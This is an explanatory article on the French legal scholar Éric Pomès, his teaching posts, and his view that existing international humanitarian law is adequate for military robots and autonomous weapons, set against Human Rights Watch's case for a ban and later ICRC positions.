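# Éric Pomès: Career and Writings on the Law of Military Robots

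## Legal training, teaching posts and first work on military robots

Éric Pomès is a French scholar of international law who writes about the law of war and military robots. He has taught at the Institut catholique d'études supérieures (ICES), a Catholic higher-education institute in La Roche-sur-Yon, and at the French army's officer schools at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, in Brittany. He has also been an associate researcher at the officer schools' research centre, the CREC (Centre de recherche des écoles de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan). His earliest traceable appearance on the subject of robots was in December 2010. In his published work, up to a 2017 article, he has argued that the existing law of war is adequate for military robots.

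The public record of Pomès's career is thin, consisting mostly of conference programmes, library notices and the affiliations printed with his articles. These show which posts he held at particular times, but not when he started or left them.

### The law and the machines

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, protects people who take no part in the fighting, or no longer do, and limits the means and methods of war. This usual short description appears in *L'enseignement du droit international humanitaire 2.0* (2025), a piece by the International Committee of the Red Cross on teaching the subject. IHL is separate from the law on whether a state may go to war, and it applies to both sides regardless of who started the war.

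Three rules of international humanitarian law come up repeatedly in connection with military robots. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, never on civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires the attacker to verify the target and choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm. *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a study from the École de guerre économique, applies all three to military robots.

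Proportionality is probably the hardest of them for a machine to apply. Telling a tank from a bus is largely a matter of perception, which better sensors can improve. But proportionality requires somebody to make a judgement, because no formula converts a number of endangered civilians into an amount of military advantage, and the legal test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not how things turned out.

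Who decides to use force depends on the kind of robot. A human operator decides for a remote-controlled robot, a category that includes most armed drones of the 2010s. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action; the French abbreviation for the lethal kind is SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*). *Les carnets du CAPS*, a review from the French foreign ministry's policy-planning staff, distinguishes a middle class of weapons that act by themselves while a human can cancel the action at any moment. According to the review, many fairly autonomous weapons already exist, and the trend is towards more autonomy.

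The three rules apply to the operator of a remote-controlled robot much as they do to a pilot or a gunner, except that the operator sees the target through a camera. With an autonomous weapon system, people have to make some of the decisions the rules require earlier, when they write the software or decide where and for how long to let the machine operate, and whatever they cannot settle in advance is left to the machine.

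The Saint-Cyr authors dispute the claim that there is a "legal vacuum", meaning that no existing law governs military robots. Arms-control law, which bans, limits or regulates particular weapons, contains no specific rules on SALA, according to a report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. States discuss whether to write some under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty of 1980. But IHL still applies to SALA. Even without a treaty on a given weapon, a state must observe distinction, proportionality and precautions to protect civilians whenever it uses that weapon.

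### The doctorate

Pomès holds a doctorate in law. The publisher's author note for his 2012 textbook, *Droit international public*, describes him as "docteur en droit" and gives his specialities as international relations and public international law. The note survives in an unofficial online copy. A July 2015 conference programme also gives him the title "Dr". No record of his thesis has been found, so its title, university, year and supervisor remain unknown.

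Two earlier works may or may not be his. In 2001 an Eric Pomes submitted a dissertation, *Le rôle des Etats dans la conquête de marchés*, at the University of Nice for a DESS, a French professional postgraduate diploma, in security, defence and economic intelligence. The 161-leaf dissertation, supervised by Christian Tafani, uses a Franco-American dispute in the space industry, between Raytheon and Thomson, to argue that states fight each other economically to keep or assert world leadership. In 2004 the Paris publisher L'Harmattan published Pomes's *Conquérir les marchés*, a 278-page book on the role of states in winning markets, whose title resembles the dissertation's. It argues that the United States was the first to adopt a "geoeconomic" strategy after the Cold War and that the European countries lagged behind.

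The two works very likely share an author, but it is less certain that this author is the lawyer of Saint-Cyr and ICES. The name matches, and a diploma in security and defence would fit the lawyer's later career. The missing accent is only weak evidence against a match, since the 2015 programme also omits it. However, no library notice or author note connects the lawyer with either work, and neither work is about the law of war.

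### The CREC and its robot programme

The CREC belongs to the schools that train the French army's future officers. Some of its researchers teach at those schools. It also brings in outside academics as associates, and Pomès was one of them in 2010.

Its interest in robots predated Pomès's first recorded contribution. The management scholar Didier Danet had taught at Saint-Cyr since 1986, apart from two years running research and academic affairs at the national school of public health in Rennes. By about 2009, the date of the *Curriculum vitae de Danet Didier*, he headed a research group called "Global Action and Land Forces", in which some twenty-five academic and military researchers studied how conflicts were changing and what that meant for armies on the ground. Battlefield robots were one of its main projects, along with irregular warfare and private military companies. On 3 July 2009,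 seventeen months before Pomès appears on a programme, Danet spoke at a study day on military robots at Coëtquidan. The title of his talk described robotisation as a technological break.

Danet has a doctorate in management science from Rennes, and he taught public management, competitive intelligence and defence economics at Saint-Cyr. Much of his published work deals with company law and the litigation strategies of firms. Because one of the main groups in the programme Pomès joined was led by a management scholar rather than a specialist in the law of war, the programme needed international lawyers from elsewhere in the schools or from outside.

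Ronan Doaré, who directed the CREC in 2010, and Gérard de Boisboissel, its research engineer, also kept the robot work going. They organised the study day at which Pomès spoke, and de Boisboissel handled the bookings. Both also edited books from the centre's meetings. Doaré edited the proceedings of the 2010 study days, and de Boisboissel edited *La guerre robotisée* (2012) with Danet and Jean-Paul Hanon, from a conference that Danet's group held in November 2011.

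The centre continued to work on the subject. CREC's *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), a note on autonomous weapons in high-intensity combat, argues that human supervision requires careful thought about where and when people can delegate important powers to an algorithm or a machine. It also warns that such combat can push states that normally respect IHL to contradict their own ethics. Danet led Saint-Cyr's research on changing forms of conflict until 2023.

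### The study day of 14 December 2010

The meeting covered the legal side of military ground robots, according to the programme for *Robots militaires terrestres* (2010), from the Centre de Recherche des écoles de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan. It ran from 9:00 a.m. to 5:15 p.m. in the Lacoste lecture theatre at the École Militaire in Paris. Industry participants paid thirty euros.

General Éric Bonnemaison, who commanded the Saint-Cyr schools, and Guy Teissier, who chaired the defence committee of the National Assembly, gave the opening speeches. The defence ministry sent Captain Cédric Fragata from its legal affairs directorate and Éric Germain from the office for defence policy and foresight. Doaré chaired one half of the day, and Éric Ghérardi, then in charge of teaching and research at the Saint-Cyr schools, chaired the other.

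The morning belonged largely to industry. Guy Caverot came from the robotics firm BA Systèmes and Jean Caron from the aerospace group EADS, and Robin Jaulmes worked on the design of very short-range drone systems. Michel Quimbert, a lawyer at the Nantes bar who also presided over the national council for the merchant navy, was on the programme as well. The questions were practical ones:

- What legal problems does a manufacturer face when future weapon systems combine drones and ground robots that interact with each other?
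- How do technical standards shape the legal position of the civilian robotics industry, and how much of that carries over to the military?
- What have lawyers worked out for drones under 25 kilograms that a foot soldier can carry, and does it extend by analogy to ground robots?
- What do past disasters suggest about the legal trouble that would follow if robots were involved in one?

Standards are relevant to a day on the law of war because much of the law that applies to robots is separate from IHL. A manufacturer whose product injures someone has to answer questions about design, testing and certification, whether the customer is a factory or an army.

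Pomès was one of four speakers in the afternoon's legal session. The others were Doaré; Thierry Daups, a public-law lecturer and associate of the CREC; and Lieutenant-Colonel Philippe Frin, a CREC researcher and specialist in the law of armed conflict. Pomès and Frin both worked on IHL at Saint-Cyr, and Frin was the more obvious in-house specialist.

Their session's general question was who bears legal responsibility when an army uses robots, and one of the four talks addressed it directly. A robot has no legal personality, so no court can convict it. According to EGE, responsibility must therefore fall on the state, the soldier, the manufacturer or whoever certified the machine. The operator is the obvious first candidate when a robot is remote-controlled, but becomes a less obvious one as the machine becomes more autonomous.

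Another talk covered robots and civil liberties in peacekeeping, including how much room there is between total security control and individual freedom. Peacekeeping robots mostly encounter civilians whom the force is supposed to protect, and using robots to patrol and film them raises concerns that the rules on attacks barely address. The two remaining talks were closest to Pomès's field. One covered the implications of robots for IHL, and the other compared drones and ground robots in international law.

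Nothing published confirms that one of those two was by Pomès, though it would be natural to assume so. Doaré and Hude collected the proceedings of this day and of an earlier one on 18 June 2010 in *Les Robots au coeur du champ de bataille* (2011), a 214-page volume whose library notice has no table of contents. No statement by Pomès about why he took up the subject has been found either.

The late afternoon covered how the international legal framework for military robots might develop and who would shape it. The day ended with plans for a CREC research programme on the "robotisation of the battlefield", a phrase Danet had used at Coëtquidan the year before and Pomès used for years afterwards.

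### The textbooks

Pomès appeared among specialists in the 2010 programme, but he also wrote more general books for students. One of these, *Droit international public* (2012), is a 447-page manual of public international law that the Paris-area publisher Studyrama issued in its "Panorama du droit" series. It is intended for students of law and political science and for candidates taking the competitive examinations for senior posts in the national, European and international civil service.

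According to the publisher's description, the book treats international relations and international law together, covering both theory (law) and practice (politics). It starts with concepts such as sovereignty and diplomacy, then turns to the actors in international law, including states, NGOs and companies. It also covers treaties and custom as sources of law, the settlement of conflicts by peaceful and military means, and specialised branches such as IHL, economic law and environmental law. The book consists of study sheets, each with a summary, definitions, diagrams, further reading, extracts and arguments on open questions.

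A second manual, Philippe Chrestia and Pomès's *Relations internationales* (2013), is shorter and more elementary. It has seventeen sheets in 203 pages and is meant for first-year students in law and at the institutes of political studies. Each sheet gives definitions, then a structured essay explaining the topic, then a debate on a topical point or a shift in doctrine.

Both books show Pomès's background, though neither is research on robots and an exam manual is weak evidence of its author's thinking. Someone who teaches the whole of international law, with IHL as one branch among several, is used to seeing general rules extended to situations that their drafters never considered. A specialist in weapons treaties might instead start by asking which weapons have a treaty.

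### Posts, 2010 to 2017

According to the 2010 programme, Pomès was then a *chargé de cours* (part-time lecturer) at both ICES and the Saint-Cyr schools. He was also an associate researcher at the CREC and at a Centre d'études et de recherches sur la défense et la sécurité (defence and security research centre).

Around 2012, the author note for *Droit international public* gave a longer list of teaching posts: the University of Nantes, Saint-Cyr, ICES and the Institut Albert Le Grand in Angers. It lists his subjects there as international relations and public international law, which is the only indication of what he taught the Saint-Cyr cadets. No syllabus has been found, nor any evidence of a course specifically on robots or IHL.

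By July 2015, Pomès's listed affiliation varied with the occasion. The University of Bordeaux's *Defence security cyber Summer School* (2015), held from 6 to 10 July on the theme "Robots, SALA and drones", listed him as "Dr Eric J. Pomes, CREC Saint-Cyr". He lectured on the legal issues around the robotisation of the battlefield. Pomès was the only one of the theme's lecturers to cover the law; the others were a colonel at the foreign ministry's policy-planning staff, an Airbus representative and a retired general. Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, gave the keynote. The university listed among the event's supporters a cyber-defence chair that the Saint-Cyr schools shared with the companies Sogeti and Thales.

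A journal published Pomès's *Robotisation et sécurité internationale* (2015) on 10 July, the last day of the school, with ICES as the affiliation. The archive entry for the article also lists IRSTEA, a national research institute for the environment and agriculture. Nothing else connects Pomès with that institute, so the listing is most likely a cataloguing error. Pomès's *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law* (2017) also lists ICES, under the English name "Catholic University of the Vendée".

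Most likely, ICES had become Pomès's main employer by 2015 and the CREC was a second affiliation that he used when he spoke to a defence audience. Academics normally sign articles from the institution that employs them, and the only description of his tie to the CREC is "associate". This remains an inference, because no contract, rank or start date at ICES has been found, and in 2010 he was a part-time lecturer at both ICES and Saint-Cyr.

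At least one other person has held posts at both institutions. Ghérardi, who chaired a session in 2010, spent ten years as provost and dean at Saint-Cyr and is also president of ICES, according to his profile at the business school ESCP. The profile does not date the ICES presidency, and Pomès was already teaching at both places in 2010, so this connection does not show how Pomès got either job. The 2017 article is the latest dated evidence that he held a post, and no current post has been found.

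## The Saint-Cyr books and the case against a ban, 2011 to 2015

Between 2011 and 2015, researchers at the CREC edited four collective books on military robots, and Pomès wrote a chapter in the last. That chapter and a July 2015 article are the earliest traceable publications on robots that are certainly his. Both appeared while states were starting to discuss autonomous weapon systems in Geneva, and in the chapter Pomès opposed a ban.

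No list of chapters is available for the three earlier books, so it is unknown whether Pomès also wrote in them. Doaré and Hude edited the 2011 conference proceedings, and Danet and colleagues edited those of 2012. The third book, *Robots on the battlefield* (2014), edited by Doaré, Danet and colleagues, includes chapters from the 2012 volume. The US Army's Combat Studies Institute at Fort Leavenworth published it as a joint project with Saint-Cyr.

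### The 2015 book

Doaré, Danet and de Boisboissel's *Drones et killer robots* (2015) has the subtitle *faut-il les interdire ?* ("should we ban them?"). The university press at Rennes published it, and its twenty-odd contributors include officers, engineers, lawyers and philosophers. According to the back cover, they do not claim a definitive answer.

Human Rights Watch was leading a campaign, begun in 2013, for a ban. In spring 2014, a session on SALA opened in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

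Two texts give a fair idea of the book's contents. *Drones et « killer robots »* is a presentation by Danet on the defence website Theatrum Belli. *In times of remote-control war* is a review in the journal *Humanitarian Alternatives* by Philippe Ryfman, a Paris barrister who specialises in NGOs. Danet's account is that of a participant, since he was an editor of the book and opposed a ban.

The book starts by distinguishing remote-controlled robots from the autonomous machines that campaigners call "killer robots". It then covers the law in force, and its last part is about whether that law needs to change. Pomès and Danet, who both opposed a ban, each have a chapter in this part, as does Jean-Marie Fardeau of Human Rights Watch, who supported a ban. Danet also wrote the book's conclusion. Ryfman praises the mix of contributors but finds the balance sometimes tips towards the military.

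### The "legal vacuum"

Much of the legal part of the book argues against the idea that robots are developing in a legal vacuum. In the Theatrum Belli presentation, Danet calls the fear of such a vacuum inept and thinks the book has conclusively refuted it. His main example is the car. Judges applied articles 1382 and following of the French civil code, the general rules on paying for damage one has caused, to road accidents, even though those rules are much older than the car. In Danet's view, existing law covers robots in the same way.

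The example shows that old rules can cover new machines. It is a weaker reason for leaving the law alone, because France eventually wrote special rules for cars in a 1985 statute on compensation for road accident victims. Courts also heard a steady stream of accident cases and could adapt the civil code's rules as they went, whereas they hear far fewer cases about attacks in war.

Caroline Brandao, a lawyer associated with the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, wrote a chapter on IHL and military robots. Ryfman reports that Brandao saw no legal vacuum in the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons and held that new technologies must conform to existing law, though some may need complementary rules. Ryfman finds this view "exaggeratedly optimistic" and attributes it to Brandao's institutional position.

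Brandao's claim is fairly modest. He argued that existing law applies to autonomous weapon systems, not that it is sufficient, and he left room for additions to it. Supporters of a ban can accept all of that. Human Rights Watch's argument does not depend on a legal vacuum, since its main complaint is that fully autonomous weapons would break rules that already bind everyone.

Other contributors described the rules in more detail. Doaré covered liability for faults and accidents. Dominik Gerhold and Marion Vironda-Dubray, from the defence ministry's legal affairs department, examined the military's obligations under IHL, and Major Christophe Masset set out the regulations for flying drones. Danet concluded that most of the useful answers could already be found. Disputes remained over how to share responsibility when a robot injures a third party, but Danet considered them no different in kind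 from the long, uncertain litigation over medical errors or industrial accidents.

This evidence is limited because the robots then in service were, by Danet's own account, remote-controlled. Experience with them shows that the law is adequate when an operator decides to fire, but it is much weaker evidence that the law is adequate for a machine that selects its own targets.

### Human Rights Watch's case for a ban

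Fardeau, then director of Human Rights Watch's French office, argued for a preventive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Ryfman lists four reasons from the chapter: such weapons could not comply with IHL, would lack human emotions, would make war easier, and would leave it unclear who is responsible for the damage they cause.

The organisation had made the argument about IHL three years earlier. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous robots could not obey the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, the last of which limits force to what a legitimate military aim requires. Roboticists had proposed two technical remedies, quantitative algorithms for assessing combat situations and "strong AI", which would try to imitate human thought. Human Rights Watch thought neither would be enough. It urged states to formally assess the impact of planned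 fully autonomous weapons, and of technology that could lead to them, even if that technology was not yet armed.

This argument is partly a prediction about technology, so better machines could weaken it. The argument from emotions depends less on the technology. A soldier can feel pity and hold fire even when the law would permit the shot, whereas a machine without feelings does only what its design makes it do. The usual reply is that machines also lack the fear, anger and desire for revenge that lead soldiers to commit many crimes. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the answer may depend on the army.

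According to one argument, autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start because a government that can fight without risking its own soldiers will face less opposition at home. Armed drones and long-range missiles already have some of this effect, so the argument applies to them too.

*Mind the Gap: The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots*, a report published in April 2015, was devoted to responsibility. A later Human Rights Watch publication lists it among several reports on autonomous weapons, including *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* from November 2013, whose title states the position Pomès disagreed with.

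Human Rights Watch held to its position in *Répondre à l'appel* (2018), whose subtitle calls a ban "un impératif moral et juridique" (a moral and legal imperative). The French branch of the campaign, the Campagne contre les robots tueurs, took the same position that November in *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018), a report aimed at the French government. The moral claim matters for the argument with Pomès because someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill will not be satisfied by being shown that the machine obeys IHL.

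### Pomès: existing norms are enough

In the Theatrum Belli presentation, Danet reports that Pomès considers existing norms sufficient to prevent and punish the abuses that people might commit with autonomous robots. This single clause is the only available account of the chapter. The chapter's title and text are missing from the public record, and Ryfman's review does not mention the chapter. The reasoning behind Pomès's conclusion is therefore unknown.

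Still, the conclusion can only hold if several other things are true:

- Existing law applies to autonomous weapon systems.
- It already forbids the abuses that people fear, such as attacks on civilians.
- It influences people before an attack, when they design, buy or deploy the weapon. Otherwise it could not prevent anything.
- After an unlawful attack, there is somebody whom a court or another state can hold responsible.
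- A ban would not prevent or punish significantly more than this.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that existing law applies, or that it forbids attacks on civilians. The disagreement is over whether that law is enough to prevent them. If Human Rights Watch is right that a certain weapon cannot tell civilians from fighters, existing law already forbids using it where there are civilians. Opponents of a ban conclude that it is redundant. Supporters answer that a general rule leaves each army to judge what its own weapons can do, and that an army that wants a weapon will judge it leniently, so states should write the prohibition down. A ban on development would also take effect earlier, before anyone had built the weapon or spent money on it.

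So the two sides could agree completely about what IHL requires and still disagree about a ban, because at this point they differ over how honestly states will apply general rules to their own weapons.

Punishment is probably the weakest point. Danet writes of abuses committed *through* robots ("par le truchement de"), which suggests a person misusing a tool. Existing law deals with that case well enough. A commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against a village is as guilty as one who shells it. The case is harder if a commander launches the weapon in good faith and it attacks a bus because its software behaves in a way nobody foresaw. Criminal law generally requires intent, or at least the conscious taking of a serious risk. Here there may be neither, so there might be nobody to convict, although the state may still owe reparation.

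Pomès and other opponents of a ban could answer that ordinary weapons malfunction too. Guided bombs occasionally go astray without anyone having committed a crime, and nobody proposes to ban them for that reason. On this view, the accountability gap is a matter of degree, and its size depends on how often autonomous weapons would do things their users could not have expected. It is unknown whether Pomès made this argument in 2015 or dealt with the case at all.

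Two other contributors, Alexandre Mayol and Julie David, proposed measures short of a ban. They suggested tracing how each robot was manufactured, registering the machines, and building risk prevention into every stage of design. These measures would make it easier to find the person responsible, and so would support Pomès's conclusion, but they also imply that the arrangements of 2015 were not fully adequate.

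### Danet: a ban would be hard to apply

Danet's own chapter also opposes a ban, on the grounds that it would have limited practical effect, largely because autonomy is so hard to define. This argument has little to do with whether existing law is adequate.

The Theatrum Belli presentation explains that autonomy, in its full sense, is the human faculty of acting by oneself under rules one has set for oneself. In law, the autonomy of the will is part of what separates a person from a thing. Danet says that if machines ever had this kind of autonomy, their military use would require a deep overhaul of existing legal and ethical frameworks. But nobody had established that the machines campaigners call killer robots would have it. Until someone defines autonomy for machines, lawmakers do not know what they are supposed to regulate.

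In Ryfman's blunter account of the chapter, Danet describes the wish to ban killer robots as a "road to hell paved with good intentions" and says that killer robots do not exist, so a special regime for them would confuse law with science fiction. In the book's conclusion, Danet says there is no risk of a military robot freeing itself from its operators. Ryfman considers the argument rigorous but rather peremptory, because it assumes that existing systems will never evolve.

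Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, another contributor to the book, had already complained about the phrase "killer robots". Jeangène Vilmer's *Terminator Ethics* (2014) argues that NGOs like the phrase partly because it is broad enough to include mines, missiles and especially armed drones, which they oppose on other grounds, while the public associates it with films. Jeangène Vilmer also considered autonomy a complicated notion and preferred regulation to a ban.

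The objection is weaker than it looks, because a treaty does not have to use the word in Danet's sense. It can define the weapon as one that selects and attacks its own targets, without anyone having to decide whether the machine gives itself its own laws. But some missile defense systems can already select and attack targets themselves, and states that own them will not want to give them up. The drafters would have to write exceptions, and other weapons might also qualify for them. This is a real difficulty, though drafters of arms treaties regularly face similar ones.

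The argument that killer robots do not exist is also weak against the preventive ban that Fardeau proposed. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had regularly used them in war.

Danet worried more generally about adding rules that nobody would follow. He expected remote-controlled robots to be the only practical concern for some time, and saw no reason to rush into new measures. He also argued that the problem with American drones was the policy of targeted killing, and that banning armed drones would only change how the United States carried it out. This argument is persuasive for remote-controlled robots, since a human makes the decision whatever the equipment. It is less persuasive for autonomous weapon systems, where the objection is that the equipment changes who decides.

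Pomès and Danet reached the same answer, but either argument could fail without affecting the other. Danet's objection would lose most of its force if diplomats agreed on a workable definition of autonomy. Pomès's argument would be weakened if courts could not hold anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

Danet and Pomès may even disagree. Danet says truly autonomous machines would require a deep overhaul of the law, while Pomès says existing norms are sufficient for autonomous robots. Both can be right only if Pomès meant machines with less autonomy, such as those that follow a program without a human in control. That seems likely, but the one-clause summary is too brief to confirm it.

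### The July 2015 article on international security

In *Robotisation et sécurité internationale*, an article in the journal *PSEI*, Pomès examined whether the spread of military robots causes international insecurity or results from it. The article covers robotised systems in general, both remote-controlled and autonomous. According to the abstract, robots can feed insecurity but can also help to remedy it under certain conditions.

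The abstract does not explain how robots feed insecurity or what the conditions are, and the full text is not available. The abstract's opening question still matters for policy. Restricting robots could help if the robots themselves make states feel threatened, but it would treat only a symptom if states buy them because they already feel threatened. Both can be true. When one state buys robots out of fear of its neighbour, the neighbour can see the purchase as a threat and buy its own, leaving each less secure than before. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. It is one way to make sense of a "complex" relationship, although Pomès may have had another in mind.

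The 2015 book mentions some uses of robots that could plausibly make a region safer, such as watching a border or scouting ground that may be contaminated by chemical weapons. This would depend on who controls the robots and why, since a drone that watches a border can also find targets for an attack across it.

Pomès granted that robots can feed insecurity, which put him closer to Fardeau than the chapter alone would suggest. Danet, by contrast, denied that the level of conflict rises with technical progress and held politics responsible. Fardeau argued that autonomous weapons make war easier, an objection IHL cannot settle because it does not govern the decision to go to war. Pomès could consistently believe that existing norms are enough to deal with abuses and that robots might still make the world more dangerous. But anyone who believes both needs a further reason to oppose a ban, since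 the danger would remain even if every robot obeyed the law.

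## The 2017 defence of existing law, and how it has fared

In 2017 Pomès returned to the question of whether existing law is adequate, this time in English and covering drones and cyberwar as well as robots. *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law: Challenges and Tensions*, published in the *Polish Political Science Yearbook*, argues that IHL is flexible enough to remain a relevant framework for armed conflict, and that claims it is obsolete are mainly political.

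### The argument

In the abstract, Pomès writes that armed conflicts have changed in nature, with civil war and "terrorism" (his quotation marks), and that the means of fighting them are increasingly technological. Some people conclude from this that IHL is outdated. Pomès concedes that the new technology creates new challenges in applying the law, but holds that the law can adapt. He infers that claims of its obsolescence are "primarily political in nature".

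IHL is indeed flexible, because most of its rules, including distinction and proportionality, do not name a technology and so apply to a drone as they do to a crossbow. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way about nuclear weapons in 1996, when it held that humanitarian law covers future weapons as well as past ones. Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also provides a procedure for unforeseen weapons. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

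The inference about politics is weaker. A flexible law can still be out of date in places, and someone who says so may be right or honestly mistaken. Showing that a claim is political takes evidence about who makes it and why. In the case of terrorism, there is some evidence that a government was looking for a way out of a rule. In January 2002 Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, advised President Bush in a memorandum that the new kind of war made the Geneva limits on questioning prisoners obsolete. Pomès may have had such arguments in mind, though the abstract gives no example.

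With robots, the pressure often comes from those who want more law, such as Human Rights Watch. Military academics have doubts too. Raduslav and Vasilescu (2026) start from the hypothesis that autonomous weapons, drones and offensive cyber capabilities create a "normative vacuum" in IHL, close to the "legal vacuum" that the Saint-Cyr authors disputed. Raduslav and Vasilescu locate the problem in distinction, proportionality and precautions themselves. Vasilescu is a colonel and a professor at Romania's national defence university. The hypothesis looks too broad, at least for remote-controlled drones, but it is not obviously political.

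The abstract does not specify which challenges Pomès had in mind, but the reference list of *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law* gives a hint. About a third of its twenty-nine titles concern cyber operations, and five concern robots or autonomous weapons. The list includes articles on distinction in an "interconnected space", on proportionality in cyber conflict, and on precautions and robotic weapons. Other entries deal with civil wars, civilians who join in the fighting, and arms control. Every title is in English, and none comes from the Saint-Cyr books or from Human Rights Watch.

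### Drones and cyber operations

The article's keywords include the three rules, drones, military robotisation and cyber war. The rules are much easier to apply to some of these technologies than to others.

Existing law is easiest to defend in the case of remote-controlled drones. A drone can circle a house for hours while its crew sits in safety. The law requires all feasible precautions, and this crew can take more of them than a pilot who passes once at high speed, so the same rule requires more of the crew. This is a good example of the flexibility Pomès describes. The main legal disputes about drones concern who counts as a fighter and whether there is an armed conflict at all, and those would arise with any weapon.

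Rodenhäuser and Mačák (2025), two legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), ask what modern armed conflicts would look like if IHL did not apply to cyber operations during them. This thought experiment is an effective argument for applying the law, because in that case an army could disable a hospital's computers without breaking any rule of IHL.

The French Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, also treats some cyber tools as weapons. Its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (French Ministry of Defence, 2021) gives the example of a computer attack on a power plant or hospital. If the plant supplies both an air-defence radar and a city, the principle of distinction may allow the attack, since the plant can count as a military objective. Proportionality then requires the attacker to estimate the harm to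 civilians when water pumps and hospital wards lose power, which is difficult because the attacker may not know what else depends on the plant. Precautions would include mapping the network first, attacking when demand is low and writing the malicious code so that it does not spread.

The old rules cover all of that, but they leave a gap for operations that destroy nothing physical. The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an expert study of the law of cyberwar that Pomès cites, was that data is not an "object" in the legal sense. On that reading, an army that wipes an enemy population's pension records without causing physical damage or stopping any system from working has not attacked a civilian object, so IHL applies to the operation but hardly restrains it.

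### A hard case for an autonomous weapon

The rules are hardest to apply to autonomous weapon systems. In an example from a footnote to the committee's 2021 opinion, a soldier faces an armed person with an adult's build but childlike features. The committee notes that even soldiers do not always resolve this the same way. The decision is very hard to program because it depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals from the surroundings. The committee does not apply the three rules to this case one by one, but doing so shows where the difficulty lies.

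The first principle is distinction, which depends on whether a person is fighting and less on age than one might expect. A child who is taking part in the fighting can be a lawful target, while an adult with a rifle may be a civilian guarding a shop. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat the person as a civilian. A soldier looks for clues such as whether the barrel is rising or whether the neighbours have fled. A machine that recognises rifles may identify one with 98% confidence and still have no information about what the person holding it intends.

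Proportionality matters only if the person is a lawful target and civilians are close by. Suppose two children are standing behind the gunman. The military advantage of stopping one gunman is usually small, so the law permits little harm to the children, but the advantage grows if the gunman is about to fire on a convoy. The machine may have no information about the convoy. A commander could address this with a crude instruction, such as never to fire when anyone else is within twenty metres. This would sometimes let a dangerous attacker go, but it would keep the machine within the rule.

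A robot is better placed to take precautions than a soldier, who has perhaps two seconds to decide and may die by waiting. A robot on its own risks only itself, so it can wait, move to get a better view or call an operator. Because more precautions are feasible for the robot, the law requires more of them. The advantage shrinks if the robot is there to protect soldiers next to it, because the time pressure then returns.

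The law is clear that even an autonomous weapon system must not fire when there is doubt, and Pomès is right that no new principle is needed to establish this. But the existing principle protects a person only if the machine can detect the relevant kind of doubt, or if a commander keeps the machine away from places where such doubt arises.

### From "the law applies" to "the law is enough"

The ICRC agrees with Pomès that existing law applies to autonomous weapon systems. In a March 2026 position paper, it treats them as subject to the same prohibitions as any other weapon (ICRC, 2026). IHL forbids weapons that users cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC adds that some systems may be indiscriminate by nature because they work in opaque ways, for example when machine learning changes how they function after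 activation and the user can no longer predict or explain what they will do. Existing law may therefore already prohibit some of the newest weapons, which is broadly consistent with Pomès's thesis.

Wood (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, reads the same rule differently, arguing that distinction is at its core a rule about how people use weapons and that critics who condemn autonomous weapons as inherently indiscriminate misunderstand it. On this reading, compliance depends on the conditions of use, so a system that would be reckless in a town might be acceptable against warships on the open sea. That seems right for most autonomous weapons, although IHL also bans weapons that nobody could aim properly anywhere. Of the recent writers, Wood is probably the closest to Pomès.

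However, the disagreement between Wood and the ICRC is a problem for the view that existing law is enough. Both start from the principle of distinction, but a government deciding whether to buy an opaque weapon could cite whichever of them supported the choice it preferred.

This is why some lawyers and researchers ask for clarification without calling the law outdated. Bruun (2022), a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, asks whether IHL gives clear enough guidance on how humans and machines may share decisions about force, and favours spelling that guidance out. The ICRC's *New technologies and warfare* likewise raises the possibility that existing rules are not clear enough for a technology with unusual characteristics. Pomès's abstract discusses only the more extreme claim that the law is obsolete, which is easier to refute. He could accept clarification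 and keep his thesis, since a flexible law can accommodate more detailed guidance. The remaining dispute would be whether that guidance should be binding.

The case for more rules has also become stronger since 2017. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) warned that artificial intelligence makes autonomous weapons far less predictable, especially "non-deterministic" AI, which can respond differently to the same input. The ICRC believes the open question is how to regulate such weapons, not whether armies will use them. It advocates regulation, so its urgency is unsurprising, but unpredictability matters to all three rules because each depends on somebody being able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do.

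Pomès has no known publications or statements from after 2017 on robots, AI or the law of war, so how he would answer these points is unknown.

### The French opinions of 2021 and 2025

France had renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons before its ethics committee considered them. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, promised that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". The ministry asked the committee for an opinion in January 2020. In its opinion of 29 April 2021, the committee endorsed this position and recommended that France also refuse to manufacture or export such weapons.

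The committee defines a fully autonomous lethal weapon narrowly, as one that can change its own rules of operation, go beyond the limits set for its use and act without any human commander assessing the situation. A French parliamentary report of 2020, which defined these weapons more broadly, had found that none yet existed. The committee accepts what it calls partially autonomous weapons, which a commander may assign to identify, classify and engage targets within limits of time and space and with technical safeguards. Many machines usually classed as autonomous weapon systems would fall into this permitted category.

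One of the committee's reasons for the refusal was that fully autonomous weapons would give no assurance of compliance with IHL. This partly supports Pomès, because the committee judged the weapons against existing law before anyone had built one. His 2015 claim that existing norms could prevent abuses required this kind of preventive effect.

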